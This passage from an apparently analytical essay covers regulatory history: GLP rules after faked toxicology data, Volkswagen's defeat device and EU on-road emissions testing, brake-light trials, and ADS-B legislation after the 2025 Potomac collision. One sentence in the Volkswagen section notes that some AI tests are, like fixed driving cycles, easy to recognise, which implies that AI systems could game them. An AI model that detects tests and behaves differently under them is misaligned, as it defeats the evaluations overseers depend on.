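The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a Washington watchdog group, has published extracts from the FDA's replies to the comments. Some laboratories and manufacturers questioned the agency's legal authority. The FDA received more than 100 objections to the section on quality assurance, including warnings that it would put small laboratories out of business. It also received more than 20 requests to exempt whole classes of product, such as medical devices. Commissioner Donald Kennedy (no relation to the senator) agreed that testing would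 cost more but kept the quality assurance section and refused the broad exemptions. He signed the final rule on December 4, 1978, and the FDA published it on December 22.

About 800 people attended FDA briefings on the rule in May 1979, and one asked about costs. The FDA had no estimate of its own, but its *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations Management Briefings, Post Conference Report, Aug 1979* (1979) gives one from the president of a large contract laboratory. He said that a long-term rat study that had cost about $80,000 three years earlier now cost nearly $250,000. He attributed half of the increase, or about $85,000, to GLP and the rest to inflation and larger numbers of animals.

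The EPA took longer than the FDA, announcing its own GLP rules for pesticides and other chemicals on November 1, 1983, eleven days after the convictions. The announcement, EPA (1983), explains that the agency proposed the rules after learning of the allegations against Bio-Test, so they are more directly linked to the scandal than the FDA's rules are.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, set up an expert group on GLP in 1978. The United States led the group, which started from the FDA's rules, according to RQA's *Global Acceptance of Good Laboratory Practice in the 1980s*, a short history from a British professional association. Swidersky's *Quality Assurance and Good Lab Practice* dates the resulting principles to 1980. In 1981, member countries agreed to accept safety data from one another if the laboratory had followed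 the OECD's principles and test methods. A company could then use one study in many countries, which gave the industry a reason to support a system it had partly resisted in the United States.

### How GLP works

GLP requires a laboratory to keep enough evidence for an outsider to work out what happened in a study and who was responsible. Charles River Laboratories (2025), a large contract testing company, lists both as purposes of GLP in its teaching slides. The rules cover safety studies that a company plans to submit to a regulator, but not early exploratory work or independent academic research.

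The table compares the main duties in the FDA's rules with the failures at Bio-Test.

| Part of GLP | Main duty | Failure at Bio-Test |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Write and approve a plan before the study, and record the reason for any change | Staff ended studies early and substituted results from another study |
| Study director | Put one scientist in charge of the whole study and its report | Responsibility passed between managers, and a report carried the name of someone who had refused to sign |
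| Specialists' reports | Include each specialist's own signed and dated findings | Managers rewrote the pathologist's conclusions |
| Quality assurance unit | Have people outside the study inspect it and report problems | Nobody independent checked that the final tests had taken place |
| Raw data | Record observations at once, with a signature and date, and leave the original visible after a correction | Staff filled in missing results and later invented animal numbers |
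| Animal care | House animals properly and identify each one | Animals drowned, escaped and were secretly replaced |
| Archive | Keep data, tissue samples and reports for a set period | Data went missing, and investigators believed staff had shredded some |
| Inspection | Let the FDA examine the laboratory and its records | The FDA accepted reports without seeing the data behind them |

The quality assurance unit was the most disputed part. It keeps a master list of studies, inspects work in progress, and adds a signed statement to the final report with the dates of its inspections. Its members may work elsewhere in the laboratory. FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations* (1984) explains that a person who works on one study may check any other study they have no part in.

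The quality assurance unit's independence is limited because it reports to the laboratory's own management. At Bio-Test, witnesses described senior managers directing the falsification. A quality assurance unit would have created more witnesses and more records, but it could not have overruled those managers.

FDA sends its own inspectors to check laboratories. FDA's *Questions and Answers* describes routine inspections, follow-up visits, audits that compare a final report with its raw data, and directed inspections after a tip or a suspicious result. The agency can also disqualify a laboratory and may then refuse to consider its studies. Under GLP, the company that submits a study is ultimately responsible for its quality, even if a contractor did the work.

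### Where the methods came from

Drug factories had worked under similar rules for years. The 1962 amendments required companies to follow "current good manufacturing practice", and the FDA issued the first detailed regulations in 1963. It was already revising them when it wrote GLP, and it published the new version in September 1978 as *Current Good Manufacturing Practice in Manufacture, Processing, Packing, or Holding*. Factories needed written procedures, batch records and a quality control unit with authority to reject a product. GLP's standard operating procedures and quality assurance unit closely resemble these requirements.

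Other parts of GLP came from ordinary scientific practice. Careful researchers already wrote protocols, dated their notebooks and kept tissue slides. A private association accredited laboratories for animal care, although the FDA did not accept its certificate as proof of compliance with GLP. A 1972 New Zealand law already provided for registering testing laboratories.

The main novelty was making all of this enforceable in research laboratories. Scientists who had answered mainly to colleagues now had to let someone from outside the study inspect their work, and a regulator could demand the raw data years later. This explains some of the hostility in the comments, where several critics complained that a quality assurance unit would interfere with the judgment of the scientist running the study.

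*Going GLP* (2016), an article in a US Army medical journal, calls GLP "a system of management controls". That description seems right, and it means the case doesn't fit the four-step scale well. Researchers had shown that a controlled trial could distinguish a good drug from a useless one, but nobody seems to have run a comparable test of whether quality assurance units made animal studies more reliable. The evidence came instead from experience in factories and from the obvious faults at badly run laboratories.

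If experience of that kind counts, most of GLP had reached the second step by 1975, because well-run laboratories already used its main elements. Similar controls were already law in drug manufacturing. No official body in the United States had written up GLP's elements as a standard for toxicology, and no proposal was pending. The FDA took only about two years to turn its draft into a workable rule, probably because it had started from a model it knew well.

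### Records and scientific quality

A study can comply fully with GLP and still be too insensitive to detect a harm. Myers, vom Saal and colleagues made this argument in *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices as a Criterion for Selecting Data* (2009). Their example was bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in some plastics and can linings that can mimic the hormone estrogen. American and European regulators had relied heavily on a few industry-funded GLP studies that found no harm at low doses, and had given much less weight to a large number of academic studies, many of which reported effects.

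Myers and his co-authors argued that GLP was a response to fraud and mainly governed record keeping. It did not ensure that researchers chose a sensitive strain of animal or used modern measurements. They considered peer review and replication by independent laboratories better signs of quality.

Rochelle Tyl, who had led the main industry-funded studies, replied in the same journal later that year. She argued that academic experiments were useful for exploring new ideas but often used few animals, one or two doses, or injections. Regulatory studies tested many animals at several doses and usually gave the chemical by mouth, as people would consume it. In a letter, Becker and colleagues, some of them chemical industry scientists, also defended GLP as a safeguard for the data regulators use.

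Tyl's reply defends large, standardized studies well, but test guidelines and the protocol, not GLP, set a study's size and doses. Myers and his co-authors were right that GLP compliance is a poor reason to prefer one study's conclusions to another's. But peer reviewers seldom see raw data, and a journal article by itself would not have exposed what Bio-Test did.

A later US government program tried to settle the BPA dispute by giving academic teams animals and tissue from a single large GLP study. The main study, published in 2018, found few effects at low doses, while several academic teams reported effects at those doses. The two sides still disagreed about which measurements mattered.

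### Later frauds

By the end of the 1982 fiscal year, the FDA had evaluated reports of 710 inspections. Inspectors found few or no substantial departures from GLP in 72% of them and major departures in 4%, or about 28. The agency concluded that the problems it had found before 1976 were "the exception rather than the rule". It proposed simplifying the rules in 1984 and did so in 1987. These encouraging figures provide little evidence about the industry in Bio-Test's day, because they begin after laboratories knew that inspectors might come.

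A laboratory that obeyed GLP could not have invented data as Bio-Test did, but lying to the government was already a crime, and the law had not stopped Bio-Test's managers. GLP was therefore useful against fraud only if it made lies harder to tell or easier to discover.

Craven Laboratories in Texas falsified measurements of pesticide residues on crops, and the fraud came to light around 1990. Monsanto later said that repeating Craven's studies cost it about $6.5 million. The case is a weak test of GLP because the EPA had applied its GLP rules to residue studies only since 1989.

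The case of the Laboratory of Pharmacology and Toxicology (LPT) in Hamburg, which held a GLP certificate, raises more serious doubts. An animal-rights activist filmed there undercover, and in 2019 former employees alleged that staff had manipulated studies. In a March 2020 letter to the European Commission, included in the EFSA document, a coalition of campaign groups alleged that LPT had replaced dead animals with live ones and recorded tumors as inflammation, and that inspectors had missed this for 15 years. If the allegations are true, LPT used some of the same tricks that Gross had found in 1976.

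The coalition called GLP a "paper trail" system. If ten rats die and a technician records three deaths, the false entry can look as orderly as a true one. The coalition wanted EFSA to commission tests from independent laboratories, with companies paying for the tests but not choosing the laboratories. GLP left the financial relationship between a laboratory and its client largely as it had been at Bio-Test, so this proposal addresses a cause of fraud that better records cannot remove. It would also be a much larger change than GLP was.

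The FDA has had similar trouble with tests of medical devices. POGO complained that the agency's device center seemed to have decided not to enforce GLP. Years later, in February 2024, the FDA warned device makers that it was seeing more unreliable data from outside laboratories, including many in China and India. Some results were identical to those submitted for other products. That September it sent warning letters to two Chinese testing firms, Mid-Link and an institute linked to Soochow University, over poor oversight of their laboratories and animals. In 2025 it said it would reject all study data from both until they resolved its concerns about falsified or invalid results.

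The FDA spotted the copied device data much as Gross had spotted the Naprosyn study, by noticing results too unlikely to be real. In Hamburg the allegations came from people who had been inside the building. Routine GLP inspection did not expose either case. It may still have deterred other laboratories from cheating, though deterrence is hard to measure. FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (2016) proposed that laboratories adopt a complete quality system, which would strengthen their internal management but still depend on honest managers.

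## Volkswagen's emissions cheating and on-road testing, 2011–2017

On September 18, 2015, the EPA accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and fully controlled the exhaust only during them. The European Union (EU) now requires new cars to pass an emissions test on public roads as well as one in the laboratory. Work on the road test began before the scandal. A committee of EU governments approved the procedure on May 19, four months before the EPA's notice, and agreed on binding limits on October 28, less than six weeks after it. The minutes of both meetings help distinguish what the scandal changed from what was already planned.

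### The laboratory test and the software

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the EU, a national authority has to certify that a prototype meets the rules, a process called type approval. The emissions test used a fixed schedule called the New European Driving Cycle. *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019), by the European Court of Auditors, describes how the car ran on rollers for 20 minutes in a laboratory with controlled temperature and humidity. The car covered the equivalent of 11 kilometers, at an average of 34 kilometers an hour and never above 120.

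A fixed schedule helps two laboratories get the same result, which the American court had required of crash tests in 1972. It also makes the test easy to recognize, a weakness that some tests of AI systems now share. When a car is tested on rollers, its wheels turn but nobody moves the steering wheel. According to the EPA's notice, Volkswagen's software monitored the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running.

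The software ran the emissions controls fully when the readings matched a test and cut them back on the road. There, the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that include nitrogen dioxide, which harms health. Volkswagen soon admitted that 11 million diesel vehicles worldwide contained such a "defeat device", the legal term for anything that improperly weakens emissions controls in ordinary driving.

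The laboratory readings were genuine, so rules on honest record keeping, such as GLP, would not have exposed the deception. Exposing it required measuring the same car outside the laboratory.

### Portable equipment

A portable emissions measurement system travels with the vehicle. A tube carries exhaust from the tailpipe to gas analyzers, which measure the concentration of each pollutant, and a flow meter measures how much exhaust the engine produces. Multiplying concentration by flow gives the amount of pollutant emitted each second. Adding up these amounts over a trip and dividing by the distance gives grams per kilometer, the unit of the European limits.

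This technology developed partly in response to an earlier scandal. In 1998 six makers of heavy diesel engines settled with the US government, which had accused them of using defeat devices in trucks. The companies then hired West Virginia University to propose a mobile system for testing trucks in use. In Europe, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre was already trying portable equipment on cars when Rubino, Bonnel and colleagues (2007) wrote *Mobile Measurement of Pollutant Emissions and Fuel Consumption of Road Vehicles*.

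The centre's engineers had to adapt equipment for trucks, which was too bulky for small cars, and decide what counted as a valid trip. They tested 12 vehicles for a study published in 2011 and added three diesels for a second study in 2013. All the cars drove the same four routes. The gasoline cars generally controlled their emissions on the road, but the diesels did not control NOx.

The centre identified the cars only by letter until 2015, when it published the models in *JRC 2011 and 2013 studies on methodologies to measure light-duty vehicle emissions*, including diesel versions of the Volkswagen Golf, Multivan and Passat. The centre stressed that it had been testing a method, not policing manufacturers. It had rented most of the cars and could not check how well their owners had maintained them. It also said the gap between laboratory and road emissions was "already common knowledge"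 and could have an innocent technical explanation, since engineers might tune an engine less carefully for conditions outside the test.

The European Parliament's *Inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017) found that officials had not generally suspected that any car made in the EU contained a defeat device, although EU law had banned such devices since 2007.

### The West Virginia University study

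The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, wanted to test European diesels in the United States, where the NOx limit was much stricter. If the cars met that limit on the road, European legislators could hardly call low emissions impractical. CAFEE (2019), the engine research center at West Virginia University, states this purpose in its timeline. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) report that the award for the study was about $69,000.

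For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) tested three cars on five Californian routes. One was a highway, three were city routes in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and one went up and down a mountain. The researchers also drove one car for nearly 4,000 kilometers between Los Angeles and Seattle. The American limit was 0.07 grams of NOx a mile, or about 43 milligrams a kilometer.

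| Car | NOx control | On the five routes | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | Trap that stores NOx | 15 to 35 times the limit | 22 mg/km |
| Volkswagen Passat | Urea injected into the exhaust | 5 to 20 times the limit | 16 mg/km |
| BMW X5 | Urea injected into the exhaust | At or below the limit, but about 10 times it on the mountain | Not tested |

The report called the cars Vehicles A, B and C. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later named Volkswagen as the maker of the two worst. On the road, the Jetta emitted about 650 to 1,500 milligrams a kilometer, yet both Volkswagens easily passed the laboratory test.

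The road tests began with warm engines, so cold starts, which tend to raise NOx emissions, did not explain the high emissions. The researchers had also checked all three cars for fault codes and found none. The Passat's emissions fell below the limit at a steady highway speed on flat stretches, so its emission controls could evidently work. Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they warned that three cars could not represent diesels in general.

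Volkswagen told regulators in December 2014 that it would recall cars voluntarily. California's regulator tested repaired cars, still found high emissions and kept asking why. On September 3, 2015, Volkswagen engineers admitted to the regulator that the cars contained a defeat device.

ICCT (2014) combined the American results with European ones, covering 15 diesel cars and 97 trips. All but one of the organizations that supplied the European data belonged to the working group helping the Commission write an on-road test. The people preparing the rule therefore had plenty of evidence of the problem a year before the scandal.

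### The votes of May and October 2015

The Commission had set up that working group in January 2011, and in October 2012 the group chose portable equipment over the alternatives. The draft then went to the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles, where national officials vote on the details of EU vehicle rules. The officials discussed it at every meeting from July 2014 but failed to reach the necessary majority on March 24, 2015.

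The European Commission's *Minutes of the 47th Meeting of the 'Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles'* (2015) record that on May 19 every country present approved the procedure except Britain, the Czech Republic and Hungary, which abstained. Britain had wanted to go further and make limits binding from September 1, 2017, but too few governments agreed. Transport & Environment, a campaign group, reported that Germany and the Netherlands had strongly supported the rules and that the car industry had tried to weaken them.

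The governments had a motive unrelated to Volkswagen. Diesel cars were the main cause of excess nitrogen dioxide in European cities, and the Commission had begun legal proceedings against 22 member states over it. According to the minutes, diesels typically emitted at least five times the NOx limit on the road.

The May vote established how to measure cars' emissions on the road but did not require cars to pass the test. Agence Europe's *Green light for RDE* (2015) explains that the procedure would apply from January 2016 for a monitoring period and would not affect type approval. The Commission planned to settle the binding limits in a second package later in 2015, and two more packages would cover particles and checks on cars already in use. When the scandal broke, on-road testing had therefore reached the fourth step on the four-step scale, but only the method was in an approved text,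 and the binding limits were still a pending proposal.

After the EPA's notice, the Commission gave governments until October 16 to settle their positions on the limits, according to Agence Europe's *Member states have week to agree on 2nd RDE package* (2015). At the October 28 meeting, Italy, Sweden, Spain, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Romania asked to put off the vote until the next meeting, and Britain wanted a longer delay. The Commission insisted on voting that day.

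### How much pollution the new limit allowed

The negotiators argued mainly over the conformity factor, which is the NOx a car may emit on the road divided by the laboratory limit. That limit was 80 milligrams per kilometer for a new diesel car, so a factor of 1.6 would allow 128 milligrams per kilometer on the road.

Some allowance was reasonable because portable equipment is less accurate than laboratory equipment. The Commission proposed 0.2 for this, and a larger allowance in the first two years. The European Commission's *Final minutes of the 51st meeting of the 'Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles'* (2015) show how widely the governments differed. The table gives the resulting limits in brackets, in milligrams per kilometer.

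| Position on October 28 | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1.4 (112) | 1.18 (94) |
| Commission | 1.6 (128) | 1.2 (96) |
| Italy | 2.5 (200) | 1.4 (112) |
| Spain | 2.3 (184) | 1.6 (128) |
| Romania | 2.8 (224) | 1.8 (144) |
| Adopted | 2.1 (168) | 1.5 (120) |

The chairman first offered 2.1, followed by 1.5 in a second step, but most governments found this too strict. They then accepted almost the same numbers, with the second step rewritten as 1.0 plus a "measurement tolerance" of 0.5 that the Commission would review every year. The revised offer also promised to keep carmakers' descriptions of their emissions controls confidential.

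The first step applied to new models from September 2017 and to all new cars from September 2019, as DieselNet's *EU's TCMV votes to adopt key elements to Real Driving Emissions test* (2015) reported. The second applied to new models from January 2020 and to all new cars from January 2021. By then a review had reduced the tolerance to 0.43, which set the limit at 114.4 milligrams.

Greg Archer of Transport & Environment called the deal "disgraceful and legally questionable" in Air Quality News' *EU car emissions test proposals a disgraceful stitch up*. The Commission welcomed the agreement, and supporters of the agreement could point out that diesels would have to become much cleaner. The European Parliament's environment committee tried to block the limits, but the full Parliament rejected its motion by 323 votes to 317 in February 2016 (European Parliament, 2016).

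Paris, Brussels and Madrid then sued, and in December 2018 the EU's General Court annulled the conformity factors, ruling that the Commission had no power to loosen a limit set by law. The Commission responded with a bill to put the factors into the law, which the European Parliament took up. A higher court overturned the judgment in 2022 because the cities had no standing to sue.

The two sides compared the adopted limit with different baselines. It was lenient compared with the law's laboratory limit of 80 milligrams or the Commission's own proposal, but strict compared with the diesels then on sale, which emitted about 450 milligrams on average, more than five times the laboratory limit.

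Neither comparison shows whether the scandal made the limit stricter or looser, because the May minutes contain no proposed factors that would indicate what governments would have accepted without it. Denmark cited consumer confidence when it asked for a tougher limit in October. But most governments wanted a looser limit than the Commission did, even with the scandal in the news, so any pressure toward strictness was fairly weak.

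### What the scandal changed

The scandal seems to have had only a small effect on the timing of the on-road test. In May the Commission had already promised to work on a proposal for binding limits by the end of September, and Germany hoped to adopt it that month. France and Britain already wanted the limits to apply to new models from September 2017, and the limits did take effect for new models then. Without the scandal, the October vote could easily have been delayed by some months, since a vote in March had failed and seven governments asked for more time. The auditors also conclude that the scandal accelerated work already under way.

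The parliamentary inquiry criticized the Commission for not steering the working group toward portable equipment sooner. It also found that governments had delayed stricter tests by six years, according to Gardner Web's *Report Cites Lax Oversight, Delays in European Emission Rules*. The inquiry concluded that carmakers could already have met the limits on the road with available technology but had chosen not to for economic reasons.

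The scandal had a clearer effect on type-approval law. At the May meeting, Sweden asked about the planned review of the main EU vehicle-approval law. A Commission official replied that the review was stalled inside the Commission "for political reasons" and that nobody could say when it would proceed. In October, Commissioner Elżbieta Bieńkowska publicly promised a revision, according to a statement reproduced in CLEPA's *European Commission on RDE agreement*.

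The revised law lets the Commission check the work of national authorities, test cars itself, withdraw approvals and fine manufacturers. Governments must also test cars already on the road. Since May 2016, a separate rule has required carmakers to disclose how their emissions controls behave under different conditions, as truck makers already had to. These changes address deliberate deception more directly than the limits do. The stalled review suggests that at least the revised law would have come much later without the scandal.

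Enforcement remained far weaker in Europe than in the United States. Volkswagen agreed to pay American authorities a $1.45 billion civil penalty and a $2.8 billion criminal fine, and to spend billions more on reducing pollution and promoting electric cars. By early 2019 no EU government had penalized a carmaker for breaking the type-approval rules, though some had used commercial or consumer law. The Commission opened cases against several governments for failing to act.

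### Cars approved under the new test

An on-road test would very probably have caught the Volkswagens, because the Jetta emitted several times the 168 milligrams allowed even under the lenient first step. On-road testing also suits the wider problem, since national authorities that retested diesels after the scandal found that nearly all recent models exceeded the limit on the road, whether or not anyone could prove that the maker had cheated.

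A carmaker could still design a car around the new test. The procedure excludes temperatures below –7 °C and aggressive driving, so a car might pass and still pollute heavily in those conditions. Regulators can look for this by testing cars outside the procedure's official limits.

By November 2018, 463 types of diesel car from 28 brands had met the first-step standard, according to figures from the German motoring club ADAC cited by the European Court of Auditors. Each had emitted no more than 168 milligrams of NOx a kilometer in its road test. Earlier diesels had averaged around 800 milligrams on the road if built to the Euro 5 standard and 450 if built to its successor, Euro 6. The new cars emitted at least 63% less than the earlier Euro 6 average, mostly because carmakers had installed better exhaust treatment. However, the 168-milligram ceiling comes from approval tests, and average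 emissions in daily use could be higher or lower.

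## Were the event and the ready method both needed?

In all five cases, a method existed before the event and a requirement came after it. The table compares how long this took. The "rule" is the first law or regulation that made the method compulsory, except for Volkswagen, where the count stops at the committee's vote on binding limits. The "working method" dates from when someone first had it working in roughly the form regulators later adopted.

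| Case | Readiness before the event | Pending proposal | Event to rule | Working method to rule | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide and controlled drug trials | Tried in the field, partly written as a standard | Yes, Kefauver's bill | 11 months (November 1961 to October 1962) | 14 years (from the 1948 streptomycin results) | Poor for efficacy trials, better for the rules on experimental drugs |
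| General Motors and car safety standards | Written as a standard for government cars | Yes, a weaker bill | 11 months (March 1966 to January 1967) | 11 years (from factory-installed lap belts in 1956) | Good for crash injuries, none for the Corvair's handling |
| Cerritos and TCAS | Written as a standard | No | 16 months (August 1986 to December 1987) | 13 years (from the 1974 demonstration) | Good only in combination with the transponder rule |
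| Faked toxicology data and GLP | In use at well-run laboratories | No | About 3½ years (July 1975 to December 1978) | 15 years (from the 1963 rules for drug factories) | Partial, because it makes fraud easier to find but cannot stop it |
| Volkswagen and on-road testing | Drafted as a rule, with the procedure approved | Yes, the binding limits | 40 days (September to October 2015) | 8 years (from the tests on cars described in 2007) | Good |

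Some of these dates are open to argument. Congress took only three months if we count from the *Washington Post* story on thalidomide in July 1962, and the FDA took a little under three years in the toxicology case if we count from its first visit to Bio-Test in April 1976. But on any reasonable choice of dates, each method had been available for years before the event, and the requirement came much faster afterward.

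The three cases with a pending proposal also produced a rule within a year, while the other two took longer. Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict this, but five cases is a very small sample. The FDA also had to draft its laboratory rules from scratch, take public comments and hold hearings, which would have slowed it down whether or not the method was ready.

### The selection problem

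All five cases are in the table because a requirement followed, so they cannot show how often disasters lead to requirements or whether a ready method makes a requirement more likely.

Suppose 100 disasters occur, a suitable method is ready in 80 of them, and one disaster in ten leads to a requirement whether or not a method is ready. That produces ten new requirements, eight of them in cases where a method was ready. Anyone who studied only those ten cases would probably conclude that readiness mattered, although in this example it made no difference.

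Hindsight adds to the problem. Once a rule exists, historians can usually find an earlier researcher who had worked on something like it, but few people look for similar research behind rules that no government adopted.

Cases chosen in this way can still test whether a ready method is always needed, because a single requirement adopted without one would show that it is not. But the five cases cannot test whether an event is needed, because each was also chosen for its event. Testing that would take a case in which a requirement was adopted without a disaster. Testing whether an event and a ready method are enough would take a case in which a disaster occurred when a method was available but no requirement followed.

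### The third brake light

American cars built since September 1, 1985, have had to carry a third brake light, on the car's centerline above the usual pair. No particular crash prompted the rule. According to TR News' *Rear Guard* (1989), the US Department of Transportation began funding research on rear lighting in the late 1960s because so many accidents were rear-end collisions and poor lighting seemed to contribute to them.

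Taxis were useful for testing new lamps because they cover long distances in heavy traffic. *Rear-End Collisions Reduced* (1974) describes an early trial in San Francisco, in which several hundred taxis carried an amber light that showed how sharply they were slowing down. Over 12.3 million miles, their rate of rear-end collisions was 60.6% lower than a control group's.

In 1975 NHTSA began a larger trial with 2,100 taxis in and around Washington. It compared four arrangements:

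- the original lights plus one high lamp in the center
- the original lights plus two high lamps that worked as brake lights and turn signals
- the original low lamps, altered to separate the running lights from the brake lights and turn signals
- the original lights alone

The taxis with the single center lamp had 54% fewer "relevant" rear-end collisions, meaning those in which the driver of the front car was already braking, so a brake light could have helped.

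Taxi drivers are not typical motorists, so NHTSA repeated the test with 5,400 telephone company cars. Reilly, Kurke and Buckenmaier (1980) report that half of the cars had the lamp and that the whole fleet covered 55 million miles in twelve months. Relevant collisions fell by 53%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, ran its own trial on New York taxis. Rausch, Wong and Kirkpatrick (1981) report in *A field test of two single center, high mounted brake light systems* that taxis with the lamp had about half as many rear-end collisions as the control group.

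NHTSA also tested a lamp that flashed to show deceleration. The flashing lamp prevented no more crashes than a steady one, so the agency could require the simpler design. Since about two-thirds of rear-end collisions happen while the front car is braking, the trials implied that the lamp would reduce all rear-end collisions by about 35%. NHTSA issued the rule in October 1983 as an amendment to its vehicle lighting standard.

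The actual effect was much smaller. The table gives the reduction in all rear-end collisions found by later studies.

| Evidence | Period | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Three fleet trials | Late 1970s to about 1980 | About 35% |
| Police reports from 50 areas | Summer 1986 | 15% |
| Police reports from 11 states | 1987 | 11.3% |
| Insurance claims | 1986–1991 | 5% |
| Police reports from 8 states | 1989–1995 | 4.3% |

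*The Effectiveness of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps* (Kahane, 1987) gives the figure for summer 1986. Kahane compared 1986 cars, which all had the lamp, with 1985 cars, most of which did not. He warned that his result was not directly comparable with those of the trials, because fleet drivers had reported every bump, even those that did no damage, while police reports cover only more serious crashes. *Effectiveness estimates for center high-mounted stop lamps* (Farmer, 1996) gives the insurance figure.

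Kahane and Hertz (1998) produced the final estimate of 4.3% in *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps*. They doubted that differences in the data could explain the whole decline and suggested that drivers might have become used to the lamp. In the trials, very few cars had one, so it would have stood out. NHTSA had warned in the evaluation plan it published with the rule that the lamp's effect might change as more cars carried it. *The High Mounted Brake Lamp* (1999) is more critical of the original research and argues that there was little evidence for the high position and no valid theory of how drivers would respond.

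The rule was still worth its cost. Kahane and Hertz calculated that, once every car and light truck had the lamp, it would prevent 92,000 to 137,000 police-reported crashes a year and avoid about $655 million in property damage, at a cost of about $206 million. The lamp had little or no effect on deaths.

These trials were probably better field evidence than regulators had for any method in the five cases, but they overestimated the lamp's long-run effect about eightfold. A trial on a few thousand vehicles cannot show what happens when every vehicle has the device. The Office of Technology Assessment had a similar worry about TCAS when it recommended equipping part of the airline fleet first.

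About eight years passed between the start of the Washington trial and the rule, which is as short as the shortest wait in the five disaster cases. So a method can be adopted without a disaster, and a disaster does not always make adoption faster. But the lamp was an unusually easy case. It cost little and was simple to fit, and motorists' groups supported it. Manufacturers had produced or imported about 4 million kits for older cars by the middle of 1986. The rule also depended on NHTSA, which the General Motors scandal had helped to create and which already had the power to issue it.

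### The Potomac River collision

On the night of January 29, 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) attributes the collision to failures in several parts of the system. At one point on its route, a helicopter flying at the maximum allowed altitude could pass only about 75 feet below an airplane approaching one of the runways. Between January 2018 and February 2025, helicopters on two routes near the airport came within 500 feet of airplanes 348 times.

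The jet carried TCAS II, the version that can tell pilots to climb or descend. About 20 seconds before the collision it announced "Traffic, traffic", but it gave no instruction because TCAS blocks instructions below 900 feet when an aircraft is descending. Its designers set such limits because aircraft waiting on the ground used to trigger false instructions in aircraft about to land. Modern transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which makes many of those false instructions avoidable, but the limits stayed the same.

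The warning the crew received was hard to use. It did not indicate where to look, so they would have had to find the helicopter on a display during a busy landing. The display could not show which way the helicopter was heading, because TCAS measures direction too crudely. The airline had also trained its pilots not to maneuver on a traffic warning alone. The NTSB thought the crew would probably have obeyed an instruction to maneuver, and that this might have prevented the collision.

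A newer technology, automatic dependent surveillance–broadcast (ADS-B), avoids some of these problems. With ADS-B Out, an aircraft finds its position by GPS and broadcasts it at least once a second, along with its altitude and speed. Since January 2020 the FAA has required ADS-B Out on most aircraft in busy airspace. ADS-B In receives these broadcasts and shows pilots nearby traffic. The FAA has encouraged ADS-B In but has not required it.

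The NTSB simulated the warnings that a system using ADS-B In would have given the jet's crew. The crew would have heard one 59 seconds before the collision, with the helicopter's direction, relative height and distance, and a second 35 seconds before the collision. The first would have given them about 40 more seconds of warning than they had.

ADS-B In does not tell pilots how to avoid a collision, and the FAA does not intend the ordinary ADS-B In traffic display for that purpose. ACAS X, a successor to TCAS, combines ADS-B with transponder signals and does tell pilots how to avoid a collision. Engineers finished the standard for the airplane version in 2018, but when the NTSB completed its report, no airline had that version in service and the helicopter version was still unfinished.

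ADS-B In was more mature. American Airlines already had it on more than 300 Airbus jets, and the NTSB had wanted the FAA to require it since 2008, according to an NTSB comparison of bills before Congress. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* (2026) reports that NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy counted 17 such recommendations since 2006, including one after a 2019 collision in Ketchikan, Alaska. By January 2025, ADS-B In had reached the third step of the four-step scale, with written standards and use in airline service, but the NTSB's recommendations had not become a bill or a draft regulation.

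However, no certified ADS-B In product existed for the type of jet that crashed. The helicopter's pilots had tablets that could show traffic through a portable receiver, and recorded data indicate that one tablet was connected to a receiver during the flight. The NTSB's simulation suggests that the tablet's software would have produced an alert 48 seconds before the collision. But the pilots normally strapped the tablets to their thighs, and the NTSB warned that such devices are no substitute for a display built into the cockpit.

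#### Rules and legislation by December 2026

The FAA restricted the airspace immediately and removed the dangerous part of the helicopter route from its charts on March 14, 2025, about six weeks after the collision. These changes directly addressed the danger, because the route had let helicopters and landing airplanes pass too close together. But they apply only locally, and requiring new equipment has proved much harder.

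Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced the ROTOR Act in July 2025, with Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington as co-sponsor. It would require ADS-B In wherever aircraft must already have ADS-B Out, and would limit when the military can fly without broadcasting. The Senate passed it unanimously that December. The Pentagon endorsed the bill but, citing costs and security risks, withdrew its support shortly before the House voted in February 2026. Fox 5 DC's *What is the ROTOR Act?* reports a vote of 264 to 133. The bill failed by one vote because the House was using a fast-track procedure that required a two-thirds majority.

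House leaders had their own bill, the ALERT Act. The original version would have required many aircraft only to carry equipment "capable" of receiving ADS-B, and it left many details to committees that included the industry. The NTSB thought this part could seriously harm its efforts to get ADS-B In adopted. After the House amended the bill, the board said the bill's required actions, once completed, would address its recommendations. The House passed it by 396 votes to 10 in April, according to CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*. Victims' families objected that the bill relied on collision-prevention technology that was not ready for the market. They expected companies to ask for waivers and Congress to face pressure to postpone the deadline.

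Talks continued through the summer. In October the Army published its own investigation, which found "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management". The findings added urgency to the negotiations, according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026). Funk's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (2026) reports that on November 17 Cruz and Cantwell announced an agreement in principle to require ADS-B In on civilian aircraft. No bill text existed yet, according to AviationPros' *Lawmakers Advance Aviation Safety Legislation, Amid FAA Funding Debacle*. In early December the two chambers had still not settled the military provisions, according to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*.

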